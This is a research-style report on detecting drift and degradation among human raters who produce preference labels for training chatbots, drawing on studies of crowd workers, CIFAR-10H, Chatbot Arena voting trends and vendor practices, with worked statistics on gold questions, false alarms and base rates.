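# Online monitoring for drift and degradation in streams of human preference labels

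## Preference labels, raters and what a change in quality means

A preference label records which of two AI answers a person chose as better. Chatbot companies buy these labels in large numbers to train their models, and public websites collect them from volunteers to rank chatbots. The people who produce the labels, paid or volunteer, are called raters. A rater who works carefully in March may be clicking at random by June, but a single label doesn't show the change because it records only a choice between two texts.

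Monitoring means trying to detect such a change while the work is still going on. A company checks a small share of each rater's labels as they arrive and raises an alarm when the results look different from before. Factories have monitored production lines this way since the 1920s. Whether the method works for raters depends on how quickly it detects a real change and how often it flags a rater who has not changed. In this report, drift is any lasting change in how a rater or group labels the same items, and degradation is drift that makes the labels less useful.

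### What a label looks like and where it goes

In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert describes two chatbots that were asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat rhymed couplets about a cheerful fish in a small round bowl. The other joked that the fish's three-second memory makes every lap of the bowl new. A rater has to say which poem is better, and neither choice is a mistake. Developers use preference labels for tasks like this, where no program can mark the answer right or wrong.

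Commercial projects collect more than a simple choice between two answers. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe how the chip company NVIDIA built a public dataset of some 40,000 comparisons. Raters compared each pair of answers on a six-step scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, with no neutral middle. They also wrote a sentence or two to justify their rating, and could reject both answers as invalid.

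For training, most developers reduce all this to a winner and a loser. They then fit a reward model, a separate model that gives every answer a numerical score r. The link between scores and labels is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The developer then uses the reward model to grade the chatbot's answers and adjusts the chatbot to get higher grades. A shorter method, direct preference optimization, updates the chatbot from the labelled pairs without a reward model (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *How Humans Help LLMs*).

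Under this formula, careless labels shrink the gap between two answers' fitted scores. Suppose nine in ten careful raters prefer answer A. The gap is then the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If the same raters flip a coin on half their items, A wins only 70% of the labels and the gap falls to 0.85. The reward model still puts A ahead, but when two answers are already close, chance can reverse their order. Liu and colleagues cite measurements of more than 20% noise in many preference datasets.

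Chatbot Arena is a public website that collects votes to compare chatbots. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. The Bradley–Terry formula can turn these wins and losses into one rating per model. On the usual scale, a model rated 400 points above another has ten-to-one odds of beating it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a public log of about 1.8 million of these votes from April 2023 to August 2024. The site, now called Arena, also sells comparisons to companies, and according to Lambert its annualized revenue reached about $100 million in 2026.

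### From developer to vendor to rater

Some developers hire raters directly, but much of the work goes through vendors, which recruit and manage raters and sell their labels. For NVIDIA's dataset, Scale AI supplied the raters for general questions, science and programming, and Translated supplied those for comparisons in thirteen languages other than English. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Thousands of people rate the output of Google's Gemini chatbot and other AI products through GlobalLogic, a company owned by Hitachi. One of them described doing dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each, in a Guardian report excerpted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*.

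Labels usually come in batches. In the typical contract that Lambert describes, worth about $500,000, the buyer discards much of the first batches while the goals and method are still being worked out. The buyer and vendor also agree on detailed instructions, which outsiders almost never see. Both practices matter for monitoring because revising the instructions partway through a contract can change the labels, just as rater fatigue can.

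Ordinary users also act as raters when ChatGPT occasionally shows them two answers to the same question and asks them to pick one. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, note that the usual checks fail here because the company cannot choose what people ask or make them answer twice. They instead draw the two answers from models of unequal strength. Over many comparisons, an attentive user should favour the stronger model, while a casual one will pick each about half the time.

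When a company controls the items, it can check raters in four common ways. It can mix in gold questions, which are items with answers known in advance. A pair in which one answer names Paris as the capital of France and the other names Lyon would make a good gold question, but the goldfish poems would not. In an expert audit, a senior rater or specialist relabels a sample of the rater's items and compares the results. An agreement check compares the labels that several raters give the same item, so it doesn't need a specialist. A self-consistency check shows a rater the same item twice and records whether the two labels match.

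Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a fully careful rater from one who is careful on only 80% or 90% of items. They found that it would take roughly 100 to 500 labels on three of the four preference datasets they examined. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would therefore have to check a few hundred of them for each weekly audit. A company that could afford that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling instead.

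Agreement between raters is cheaper to measure but easy to misread. NVIDIA collected three to five labels per item, and Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89 on a scale where chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. They calculated that figure after keeping only the three labels closest to one another and dropping the items on which even those three were far apart. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which covers the dataset's predecessor, also describes removing the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. The 0.89 is a good sign for the cleaned dataset, but it is very weak evidence of how carefully raters were working in a given week.

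### Four reasons for the same fall

Suppose a careful rater passes 90% of gold questions and misses the rest through slips or honest disagreement with the official answer. A rater who clicks at random passes 50%, and one who does so on half the items and is careful on the rest passes 70%. If a vendor's raters as a group passed 90% in the spring and 80% in the summer, at least four different events could have caused the drop.

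The raters may be taking less care. If each of them now flips a coin on a quarter of the items, the pass rate drops to 80%. Liu and colleagues call the share of items a rater judges with care the commitment level, η, which in this case has fallen from 1 to 0.75. They mention exhaustion as one cause, and ten-minute limits are unlikely to help. Careless raters may also hand the work to an AI. OpenAI has thousands of contractors who help to improve its models, and Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several had lost their jobs for doing this. They had used AI on evaluation tasks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). A chatbot may well pass the gold questions, so the score could stay the same even though the rater has stopped judging.

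A rater can also read every word but apply a different standard. For example, a rater who used to reward thorough answers may come to prefer short ones. If the gold questions date from the earlier period, and one in ten now goes from a pass to a failure, the score falls to 80% even though the rater is just as careful. A self-consistency check would not detect the change, because the rater would give the same label if shown the same item again the next day. The change may even be an improvement, if users like short answers. Chen and colleagues found a shift in standards on Chatbot Arena, where voters grew harsher towards models that had not changed.

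Harder items also lower scores, even when raters are as careful as before. If gold questions about capital cities are replaced by questions about subtle bugs in long programs, careful raters who passed 90% of the old questions might pass 80% of the new ones. Agreement scores fall even more. When 90% of careful people prefer the same answer, two of them chosen at random will agree 82% of the time. When the answers are closer in quality and only 60% prefer the same one, they will agree 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement can drop like this simply because the models being compared have become more alike in quality.

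The last possibility is that the pool of raters has changed. If the vendor replaces half its raters with newcomers who pass 70%, the average falls to 80% even though no rater's pass rate has changed. Pools vary a lot between jobs. In NVIDIA's project, 57% of the raters for general questions were in the United States, compared with 25% of those for programming, where India and Egypt together supplied more than a third.

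Each cause calls for a different response. Careless raters may need rest, better pay or replacement. A shifted standard calls for clearer instructions or new gold questions, while harder items call for no action against the raters. The labels alone are often not enough to identify the cause. Wang and colleagues noticed that Scale AI's raters gave mostly firm verdicts, while the verdicts of Translated's raters clustered around a near-tie. They suggested that the two vendors might have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual questions might have been easier, so that the answers differed less in quality. They could not decide between these explanations because each vendor had labelled different items.

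Chen and colleagues got further because the Arena log let them control for more factors. They used only pairs of models whose versions were fixed, and adjusted for the language and difficulty of the requests. By following the same voter identifiers over months, they could separate a change within people from a change in who was voting. They also tracked how often the stronger model won among votes that chose a winner, since less attentive voters would push that share towards one half. A company that wants to do the same needs a stable identifier for every rater and some items that never change, and has to set up both before the labels start to drift or degrade.

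### Speed against false alarms

Suppose one label in twenty is a gold question. A rater who produces 1,000 labels a week is then checked fifty times a week, and the results arrive one at a time, each a pass or a failure. The rater may change after the tenth check, after the thousandth or never. After each result, the company has to decide from the results so far whether to raise an alarm or wait for more evidence. A false alarm is one raised when nothing about the rater has changed.

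A good monitor has a long average run length, which is the mean number of checks before it signals when nothing has changed, and a short detection delay, which is the number of checks, or labels, between a real change and the signal. A crude rule is to raise an alarm when the rater fails a certain number of gold questions in a row. Requiring more failures lengthens the average run length but also the detection delay. The table gives the averages for this rule, in checks, with the count of failures starting from zero at the moment of the change.

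| Failures in a row before an alarm | Average run length, careful rater (90%) | Average delay after a fall to 70% | Average delay after a fall to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 110 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 51 | 14 |

Flagging a rater after two failures falsely flags a careful one about every two weeks, which is too often for any vendor to tolerate for long. Requiring a third failure lengthens that to about 22 weeks. But a rater who becomes careless on half the items then goes unnoticed for 51 checks on average, or about 1,000 labels, of which about 500 are random. Better rules exist, but with any of them, getting an earlier alarm from the same checks means accepting more false alarms.

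Many raters label too few comparisons to be monitored individually. NVIDIA's 40,000 comparisons each received three to five labels from a pool of 6,400 people, which is somewhere between 19 and 32 labels per person on average. If one question in twenty were a gold question, each person would be checked only once or twice on average. In a project like this, a company could monitor the vendor as a whole and perhaps a few very busy raters, but hardly anyone else.

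Auditing labels after a project has ended is in most respects easier than monitoring them as they arrive. The auditor has all the labels, picks a sample size, draws the sample and decides once, so there is only one chance of wrongly flagging a careful rater. A monitor repeats the decision, so the risk of a false alarm accumulates. If a weekly test wrongly flags a careful rater 5% of the time, the probability that it does so at least once in twenty weeks is 64%.

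One weakness of the audit is that an average doesn't show when a rater's work changed. Liu and colleagues assume that a rater's commitment level is the same for every item. Someone who was careful for the first half of a project and clicked at random for the second would pass about 70% of gold questions overall, as would someone who was careless on half the items throughout, but only the first rater would have produced a block of reliable labels. An auditor who keeps the labels in order can look for the change, with plenty of evidence from before and after it. A monitor has only the few checks that have come in since the change, but an alarm during the project leaves time to talk to the rater or stop sending them work. Once the project is over, the company can only discard the bad labels or pay to have them redone.

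## How often crowd workers' quality changes

An early alarm is useful only if raters' quality changes often enough. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of a vendor's 1,000 careful raters each month. If one rater becomes careless that month, the company gets about ten false alarms and at most one true one. If fifty do, most of the alarms can be correct. Estimating the base rate, which is the share of raters whose quality changes in a given period, requires following the same raters over time.

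Most of the evidence concerns crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online such as describing a photograph or judging whether a message is offensive. For years the usual place to hire them was Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for such jobs.

### Nine million annotations

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, expected workers to tire or cut corners over the months. They studied about nine million annotations that Mechanical Turk workers had made for Visual Genome, a public collection of labelled images. In one job, which ran for nine months, workers picked out parts of an image and described each in a short phrase. The other two jobs ran for three months each. In one, workers wrote questions and answers about images, and in the other they voted on whether other people's questions and answers were relevant and correct, fifty pairs at a time. All the workers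 lived in the United States and had an approval rating (the share of their past work that clients had accepted) of at least 95%.

The busiest fifth of workers completed about 90% of the tasks, and the busiest 1% of describers each worked the equivalent of 45 eight-hour days. Hata and colleagues focused on people who had done at least 100 tasks, which took five to seven hours. They counted a description or question as correct if a majority of other workers voted for it, and scored voters by how often they agreed with the majority of three. The majority vote was a good measure of correctness, since the researchers' own judgments matched it in 98.2% of 1,000 cases and new voters six months later reproduced 99.3% of 15,000 decisions.

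Workers' accuracy hardly changed between the start and end of their time on a job. The last column of the table gives an upper limit calculated from these figures.

| Job | Workers with 100+ tasks | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Average change, up or down (standard deviation) | Most who could have changed by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points (5.6) | 10% |
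| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points (3.3) | 4% |
| Voting on questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points (3.4) | 4% |

Some of the average change is due to chance. The median question writer in the table completed 220 tasks of fourteen question-answer pairs each. If "start" and "end" each cover a tenth of that work, or 308 pairs, a worker whose skill never changed would still show a difference of about two points on average.

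An average of three points could nevertheless conceal a few people who changed a great deal. The standard deviations limit how many. If changes have mean m and standard deviation s, Cantelli's inequality puts a cap on the share that can reach 20 points, whatever the shape of the distribution:

share ≤ s² / (s² + (20 − m)²)

A rater at 90% who becomes careless on half the items falls to 70%, a drop of 20 points. At most 3.3² / (3.3² + 16.9²), or about 4%, of the question writers could have fallen that far, and this cap also includes people who improved by that much. The cap for the voters may be too low if a worker's own vote counted towards the majority of three, because a careless vote would then have helped decide the verdict it was scored against. In that case, carelessness on half the items would lower agreement by about 13 points instead of 20, and up to 11% of the voters could have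 fallen that far.

Hata and colleagues also used question writers' average accuracy on their first five tasks to predict their accuracy on the last tenth of their work, for writers who did at least 200 tasks. The prediction was off by 3.4 points on average, compared with 6.9 for guessing the average of all workers. Five tasks contain seventy question-answer pairs, and other workers checked every one. A company that makes one label in twenty a gold question needs 1,400 labels from a rater to collect as many results. Using 200 tasks and a fitted learning curve reduced the error to 1.4 points, but for writers who did only slightly more than 200, those tasks included some of the ones being predicted.

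The voters also got about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds a vote to under 3.4, without becoming less accurate. A monitor that flags workers for speeding up would have flagged people who had only become more practiced. In a separate experiment, the standard workers had to meet to be paid had little effect on their accuracy.

### What the averages leave out

All three jobs involve things anyone can see in a picture, such as whether a zebra has stripes. The answers are not in dispute, so a worker can settle into a routine and stay accurate for months. Choosing between two poems takes more thought each time, and these data don't show whether workers can sustain that equally well.

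The table also includes only workers who reached 100 tasks. A quarter of the describers did, along with 6% of the question writers and 5% of the voters. Someone who lost interest after forty tasks, did ten more badly and left doesn't appear. The workers who stayed matter most to a buyer because they produce most of the labels, but a vendor also has to monitor its newcomers.

Comparing a worker's accuracy at the start and end cannot reveal a lapse in the middle. If a careful worker does 400 tasks and becomes careless on half the items in twenty of them, accuracy over the whole period falls by one point. Hata and colleagues plotted accuracy against the percentage of each worker's career completed and averaged over all workers, which hides bad weeks that come at different times for different people.

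Accuracy can also miss a loss of effort. Some workers came to write nearly the same vague but true phrases for almost every image. Hata and colleagues estimated that about 7% of describers and 2% of question writers worked this way. These figures are not rates of change, because the test identified workers whose phrases were repetitive on average. Preference labels could have a similar problem, since a rater who always picks the longer answer could look steady on gold questions for a long time.

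Other results from the same period mostly suggest stability or improvement. In *Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011), workers who did more tasks were very slightly more accurate, although the number of tasks explained less than 3% of the variation. That compares different people, and the better ones may simply have stayed longer. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), 674 workers labelled videos, and their quality rose as they got used to the job. A real change detected by a monitor can therefore be an improvement.

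*A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024) found that workers' accuracy on particular sets of tasks often differed from their overall accuracy. For two workers with more than 50,000 labels each, accuracy on neighbouring sets was correlated at above 0.3, so good and bad spells tended to last a while. However, runs of easier and harder sets could produce the same correlation, and two workers are too few to show how common such spells are.

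### Eighteen workers out of 2,571

The public dataset CIFAR-10H is better suited to finding short changes because it keeps every answer in order. Each of 2,571 crowd workers sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat, ship or truck, with ten attention checks mixed in. Their average accuracy was 94.9%. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked for workers whose accuracy varied, as realistic examples for training software that decides when to hand a case to a human expert. They compared each worker's first 100 images with the last 100 and found 18 people whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points.

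Chance alone would produce a few. For a steady worker with the average accuracy, the difference between the two halves has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 100 × 0.949 × 0.051) ≈ 3.1 points

A fall of more than 10 points means at least 11 extra errors, or about three and a half standard deviations. The exact binomial probability is 0.046%, so about one of 2,571 such workers would fall that far by chance. But less accurate workers have noisier scores. If a tenth of the workers were steady at 85% and the rest at 96%, the overall average would still be 94.9%, but about five would fall that far by chance. Counting the workers who rose by more than 10 points would help check how many of the falls were due to chance, since steady workers' scores rise by chance as often as they fall.

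That leaves roughly 13 to 17 real drops in accuracy, or 0.5% to 0.7% of workers in a single sitting. Other people stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images did not cause the drops. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images before their accuracy collapsed. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120, recovered completely and passed nine of the ten attention checks. Several stayed near 10%, the accuracy expected from random clicking, for most of the session, which looks more like a lack of effort throughout than a change. Nine of the 18 workers passed enough attention checks to stay in the dataset.

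The count also misses brief lapses. Clicking randomly on ten images would lower a good worker's score for that half by less than nine points, which is usually below the threshold for counting a drop. Since nobody followed these workers into a second session, we also can't tell whether the one whose quality collapsed was back to normal the next day.

### Tiredness within a day and over a term

Fatigue within a session is easier to document than decline over months. An abstract from the *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024), held at Destatis, Germany's federal statistics office, describes an experiment in which people labelled tweets in batches of fifty. The later a tweet came in its batch, the less likely they were to mark it as hateful or offensive, and this held in all five versions of the task. The researchers had put the tweets in batches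 at random, so the order itself probably caused the difference. The workers may have put less effort into looking for offensive content as they went on, or reading so many tweets may have raised their threshold for what counts as offensive.

The quality of specialists' work also varies during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography workshop where 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They also cite a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, whose drafts needed more correction as the day went on and somewhat less after lunch. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers given very short breaks stayed longer in batches lasting hours, though this is evidence about retention rather than accuracy.

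A rater whose work gets worse every afternoon and recovers by the next morning hasn't drifted in any lasting sense. If the rater keeps regular hours, every weekly score includes the bad afternoons, so a weekly monitor has no change to detect. But a move from morning to evening shifts can cause a real and lasting fall in the score without any change in the rater's attitude or skill.

The clearest decline over a longer period appears in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), in which three students classified the same tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. They worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets between March and May. Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Nobody joined or left, so a change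 in the pool cannot explain the decline, and agreement hardly varied with tweet length. The researchers say the students became less engaged. Two of them gave longer and longer runs of the same label, and the sharpest fall in agreement coincided with the end of a university quarter, when students have more tests and deadlines.

But agreement is weak evidence of quality here. When all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, their agreement was 0.98, and when the labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a mood and a sense of the borderline cases. The students may also have been sitting together and talking, which would have made the first batches look better than they were. The average length of runs of identical labels grew from about 1.4 to at most 1.9, while shuffling the dataset's final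 labels at random would give about 1.6. The evidence for a real decline is therefore fair, and the evidence that the students were labelling without thinking is weaker. In either case, the three students had the same exam timetable, so their results are closer to one observation than to three.

### When the platform changes

Mechanical Turk as a whole has got much worse. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, recruited 1,331 people on the platform between May and September 2024 and gave them short questionnaires with five simple checks. One check asked whether a person who has just been diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. Fewer than 20% of ordinary workers passed all five. Their errors went beyond occasional slips, since their answers to the questions and to reworded versions of the same questions were almost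 unrelated (an average correlation of 0.11 in the main experiment). Among "Masters", whom Amazon selects for good past work, at least 90% passed and the correlation was about 0.7.

Requiring the 95% approval rating that Hata and colleagues relied on made practically no difference in 2024. Shimoni and Axelrod call the old advice to require it obsolete, since almost everyone on the platform now qualifies. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* suggests this is because academic clients usually have to pay everyone who finishes a study, so an account can produce rubbish for years with few rejections.

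Respondents on Prolific, a rival to Mechanical Turk aimed at researchers, have done much better on quality checks. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports the same five-minute survey on both platforms. Its checks flagged 83.7% of the 49 Mechanical Turk respondents for using a chatbot, and 8% of the 50 on Prolific. Even with samples this small, the gap is far too wide for chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group also connected from closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together or were the same people. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* likewise found Prolific's respondents the most attentive of those on several platforms, while most Mechanical Turk users passed the familiar attention checks and failed a less familiar one. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) mentions a study by Webb and Tangney that could use the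 data from only 2.6% of the people it had recruited on Mechanical Turk.

None of this shows that individual workers deteriorated. The people who answered in 2024 may not be the people who described images for Visual Genome a decade earlier, and much of the fall may come from careful workers leaving and careless ones arriving. A company may also know little about who is doing the work. In a Microsoft study, *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, Naderi and Cutler (2025) followed 1,834 supposedly American workers on Mechanical Turk through more than 69,000 sessions of rating video quality over six months. They detected 68% of these workers using a remote desktop at least once, compared with 3% of 3,180 people on Prolific. A remote desktop lets someone elsewhere control a computer in the United States.

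For a monitor, the account matters more than the person using it. If a careful worker sells or lends an account to a careless one, the gold-question score drops as it would if the first worker had stopped trying, and a chart can detect either drop equally well. A newcomer with a new account has no earlier record to compare with, so an entrance test or a fixed minimum score is more useful than a monitor for change.

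Even if the whole collapse came from individual workers getting worse, the share who did so each month would be modest. Shimoni and Axelrod cite a 2019 study that found good data from ordinary workers. Suppose nine in ten workers would have passed the five checks then, and two in ten passed in 2024. If nobody had joined or left in those sixty months, about 2.5% of the remaining careful workers would have had to become careless each month. People did join and leave, so the true figure was probably lower.

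### A working figure

No public study appears to have followed paid preference raters over months and measured how often their quality changes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stressful work could shift what raters reward, but they offer this as a hypothesis and have not measured it. They point out that public preference datasets don't reliably identify the rater and usually leave out workload and breaks. Vendors have those records and could quickly calculate the base rate, but anyone else has to estimate it from studies of people who labelled photographs.

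A defensible estimate is that 0.5% to 5% of established raters a month have a lasting fall in quality of about 20 points. The upper end is based mainly on Hata and colleagues, whose figures imply that at most 4% to 11% of long-term workers changed that much. The average worker in their data was active for about six weeks, and spreading the changes over that time gives a ceiling of 3% to 8% a month. The true rate in those jobs was well below this ceiling, because some of the changes would be improvements or luck and long-term workers probably stayed longer than average. But preference labelling is harder and more tedious to do carefully, and raters can now easily have a chatbot do it for them, so the range still extends to 5%.

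The lower end of the range is mostly judgement. The Visual Genome data would fit a rate close to zero, but 0.5% to 0.7% of the CIFAR-10H workers slumped within one sitting, and it would be surprising if a month of work produced fewer lasting changes than that. A reasonable single estimate is 2% a month. At that rate, a vendor with 1,000 established raters would expect about twenty to start doing poor work each month, though five or fifty would not be very surprising.

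Short lapses are probably more common. A rater who produces 1,000 labels a week completes about 22 blocks of 200 in a month. If each block independently had the same 0.6% risk as a CIFAR-10H session, about 12% of raters would have at least one bad block in a month. The real share could be smaller, because the same few people may lapse repeatedly. Most such lapses would end before a monitor with ten gold questions per block could do much about them.

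The changes also won't be spread evenly over time. As the Setswana team shows, one timetable can affect everybody at once, and a pay cut or a stricter time limit could do the same to a vendor's whole workforce. In a pool of 1,000 raters, an average rate of 2% a month might mean that twenty raters change every month, or that almost none change for most of a year and then two hundred change in the same week.

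## Labels that change although raters have not become careless

When the labels of two hundred raters change in the same week, the raters may have come to expect more of the answers, received new instructions or been given different items. These causes usually affect many raters at once, so a monitor that cannot distinguish them from carelessness will wrongly flag many careful raters.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged chatbots

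The best evidence of such a shared change is the harsher voting that Chen and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena. Their method relies on frozen pairs, which are pairs of AI models whose versions never change, such as the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. Visitors judged many of these pairs repeatedly. Chen and colleagues excluded 23 of the site's 129 models because their names could point to a changing version, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs between May 2023 and August 2024.

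For each vote they recorded whether the visitor had rejected both answers by choosing "both are bad", and then fitted a simple equation:

chance of rejection = usual level for that pair + β × months since May 2023

Each pair has its own usual level, so β measures only how verdicts on the same two models change. The estimate is 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), on an average rejection rate of 17.1%. In 2024, visitors cast 92% of these votes, and most pairs were on the site for only a few months, so the long trend is estimated from many short, overlapping trends. Fourteen pairs had at least fifty votes in mid-2023 and at least fifty in 2024, which allows a direct comparison of their rejection rates. The rate rose in all fourteen, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

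The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed the same. When voters did pick a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model 66.5% of the time, and this share had a trend of 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). Random clicking would have pulled it towards 50%. The largest fall within the 95% interval is 1.9 points over the months of 2024 in the data. Since 66.5% is 16.5 points above chance, a fall of that size would mean that about one in nine of these votes had become random. Voters may therefore have become somewhat less careful, but rejections rose by about 14 points over the same months. The evidence from 2023 is less clear, because the stronger model's share fell by as much as nine points early on, when few people were voting on a small set of models.

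This test would miss careless raters who reject every pair unread, because they never pick a winner and so don't change the stronger model's share. A paid rater in a hurry might do this, though volunteers have little reason to.

### Other explanations for the rise

Chen and colleagues tested several possible causes of the rise other than the voters themselves. The main estimate of the rise was 1.71 points, and the table shows how much of it remained in each test.

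| Possible cause | Test | Rise in rejections per month |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | Adjust for language, coding, maths, difficulty and length | 1.57 points |
| Harder requests | Use only easy, one-message requests in English | 1.30 points |
| Hidden changes in how companies ran the models | Use only models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 points |
| Changes to the website | Compare only votes cast between one change to the page and the next | 1.03 points |
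| A surge of visitors in the last week | Drop that week | 1.56 points |

A clear rise remains every time. But the public log doesn't include the text of the requests, so we can't rule out that they became harder in ways the difficulty tags don't capture.

The pool of voters changed too, but Chen and colleagues still found a rise of 1.90 points a month when they compared votes from 24,508 voter identifiers with earlier votes from the same identifiers. When the same identifier judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though with a standard error of 0.68. Newcomers also became harsher. The chance that a voter's first recorded vote was a rejection rose by 1.25 points for each month later it was cast. Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison did not make the next verdict harsher, so voters seem to have adjusted slowly to better AI.

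Arena tells voters apart by network address (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*), so an identifier does not always correspond to one person. A university can put hundreds of people behind one address, and a person who moves from home to a café gets a second one. If harsher voters replaced milder ones behind the same address, the identifier would seem to become harsher although nobody had changed. But the rise was steeper within identifiers than among newcomers, which replacement alone should not produce. Some of the rise therefore probably came from individuals becoming harsher, though the data cannot show how much.

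Higher expectations also cannot be fully separated from closer reading, which would reveal more faults in the same answer. But closer reading should also have made voters better at picking the stronger model, and they did not improve, so higher expectations seem the more likely explanation. The arrival of better chatbots could have raised expectations, but average model quality on the site rose at a nearly constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit equally well.

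### What a monitor would have shown

Suppose a vendor's raters drifted as fast as Arena's voters. Each rater judges fifty frozen pairs a week, or 200 in four weeks, and at first rejects both answers 17% of the time. The company raises an alarm if the four-week figure reaches 25%, which is three standard deviations higher. A rater who never changed would reach that limit by chance about once in 350 four-week periods. If the rejection rate climbs by 1.9 points a month, more than nine in ten raters will trigger an alarm within six months, even though none has become careless.

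A monitor that recorded only which answer won would not raise a false alarm, because voters chose the stronger model as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the start. Gold questions also avoid this false alarm if they force raters to choose between two answers, but not if raters can reject both and the company counts a rejection as a failure.

A chart of all the site's votes, including those on new models, would have been misleading in a different way. It would have looked stable because better answers and harsher voters roughly cancelled out. The overall rejection rate was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the models improved so much over that time that an average model from the last month would be expected to score 78% against an average one from the first.

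The same difference between absolute and relative verdicts appears on a much smaller scale in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), for which two people labelled examples of antithesis in research papers and marked some as annoying. One of them marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The jump was barely visible in eighty hidden repeats, where only two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed back. But the examples came in random order, so the shift affected old and new papers alike and did little harm to comparisons between them.

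### Subtracting the shared trend

A shared trend can be removed if enough raters judge the same unchanged material. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with eighteen frozen models that had at least 10,000 votes each. Rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month across the eighteen, and the rise was significant for seventeen of them. A company with a separate chart for each model would have concluded that seventeen models were getting worse.

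For each model, Chen and colleagues then estimated the month-by-month change using only frozen pairs that did not include that model, and subtracted this change from the model's results. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month, but three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

The same subtraction can be applied to a rater:

adjusted change = rater's change on frozen pairs − average change of the other raters on frozen pairs

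If a rater's rejection rate goes from 17% to 26% while everyone else's goes from 17% to 24%, the rater's change is two points after subtracting everyone else's. With 200 checks before and 200 after, chance alone produces differences of about four points, so the company has no reason to contact the rater. Chen and colleagues applied this correction to models but not to individual voters. It will work less well on raters if some raters' standards rise much faster than others'.

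Frozen models still receive new requests every month. A company that controls its items can also save the request and both answers, so that the item does not change.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used a single saved item in this way. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to score AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included the same human-written idea in both. Between the rounds, they used the first-round scores to improve how their system selected ideas. The apparent gains from this disappeared once they adjusted for the change in each researcher's score for the repeated idea.

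That average change was only 0.44 points on a ten-point scale and could have been due to chance (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01). Individual scores were far less stable, so a researcher's score for the idea would have to move by about 4.4 points to show with confidence that their opinion had changed. One repeated item can therefore give a rough estimate of a group's drift but provides almost no information about an individual's. If the errors are independent, averaging over twenty repeated items would reduce this threshold to about one point.

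### New instructions and different items

Sometimes the company causes the drift on purpose. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes fifteen versions of a chatbot that plays characters created by its users. By the twelfth version, the chatbot was using far too many emojis, so the developers changed the raters' guidelines and the mix of training data, and emoji use fell. Companies should recheck their gold questions after such a revision, since the response marked as correct under the old guidelines may have too many emojis under the new ones.

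The developers otherwise kept the guidelines almost constant, yet labels from different months still looked very different. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 matched the raters' labels on 72.5% of one set of September comparisons but only 57.2% of the October ones. Some of the drop may have occurred because models do best on data like their training data. A company using this model to check its raters would still have seen agreement fall by 15 points in a month. The raters had probably not reversed their standards, because a later model trained on all the batches matched their labels on about 74% of the comparisons in each batch.

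Raters also find it harder to choose between answers as models improve. *Llama 2* (2023) covers more than a million preference comparisons that Meta collected in fourteen weekly batches. As the chatbot improved, raters increasingly said that one answer was only negligibly better or that they were unsure. Meta was also asking raters to write harder requests and hold longer conversations, and it was adding new raters, so several causes other than carelessness overlapped.

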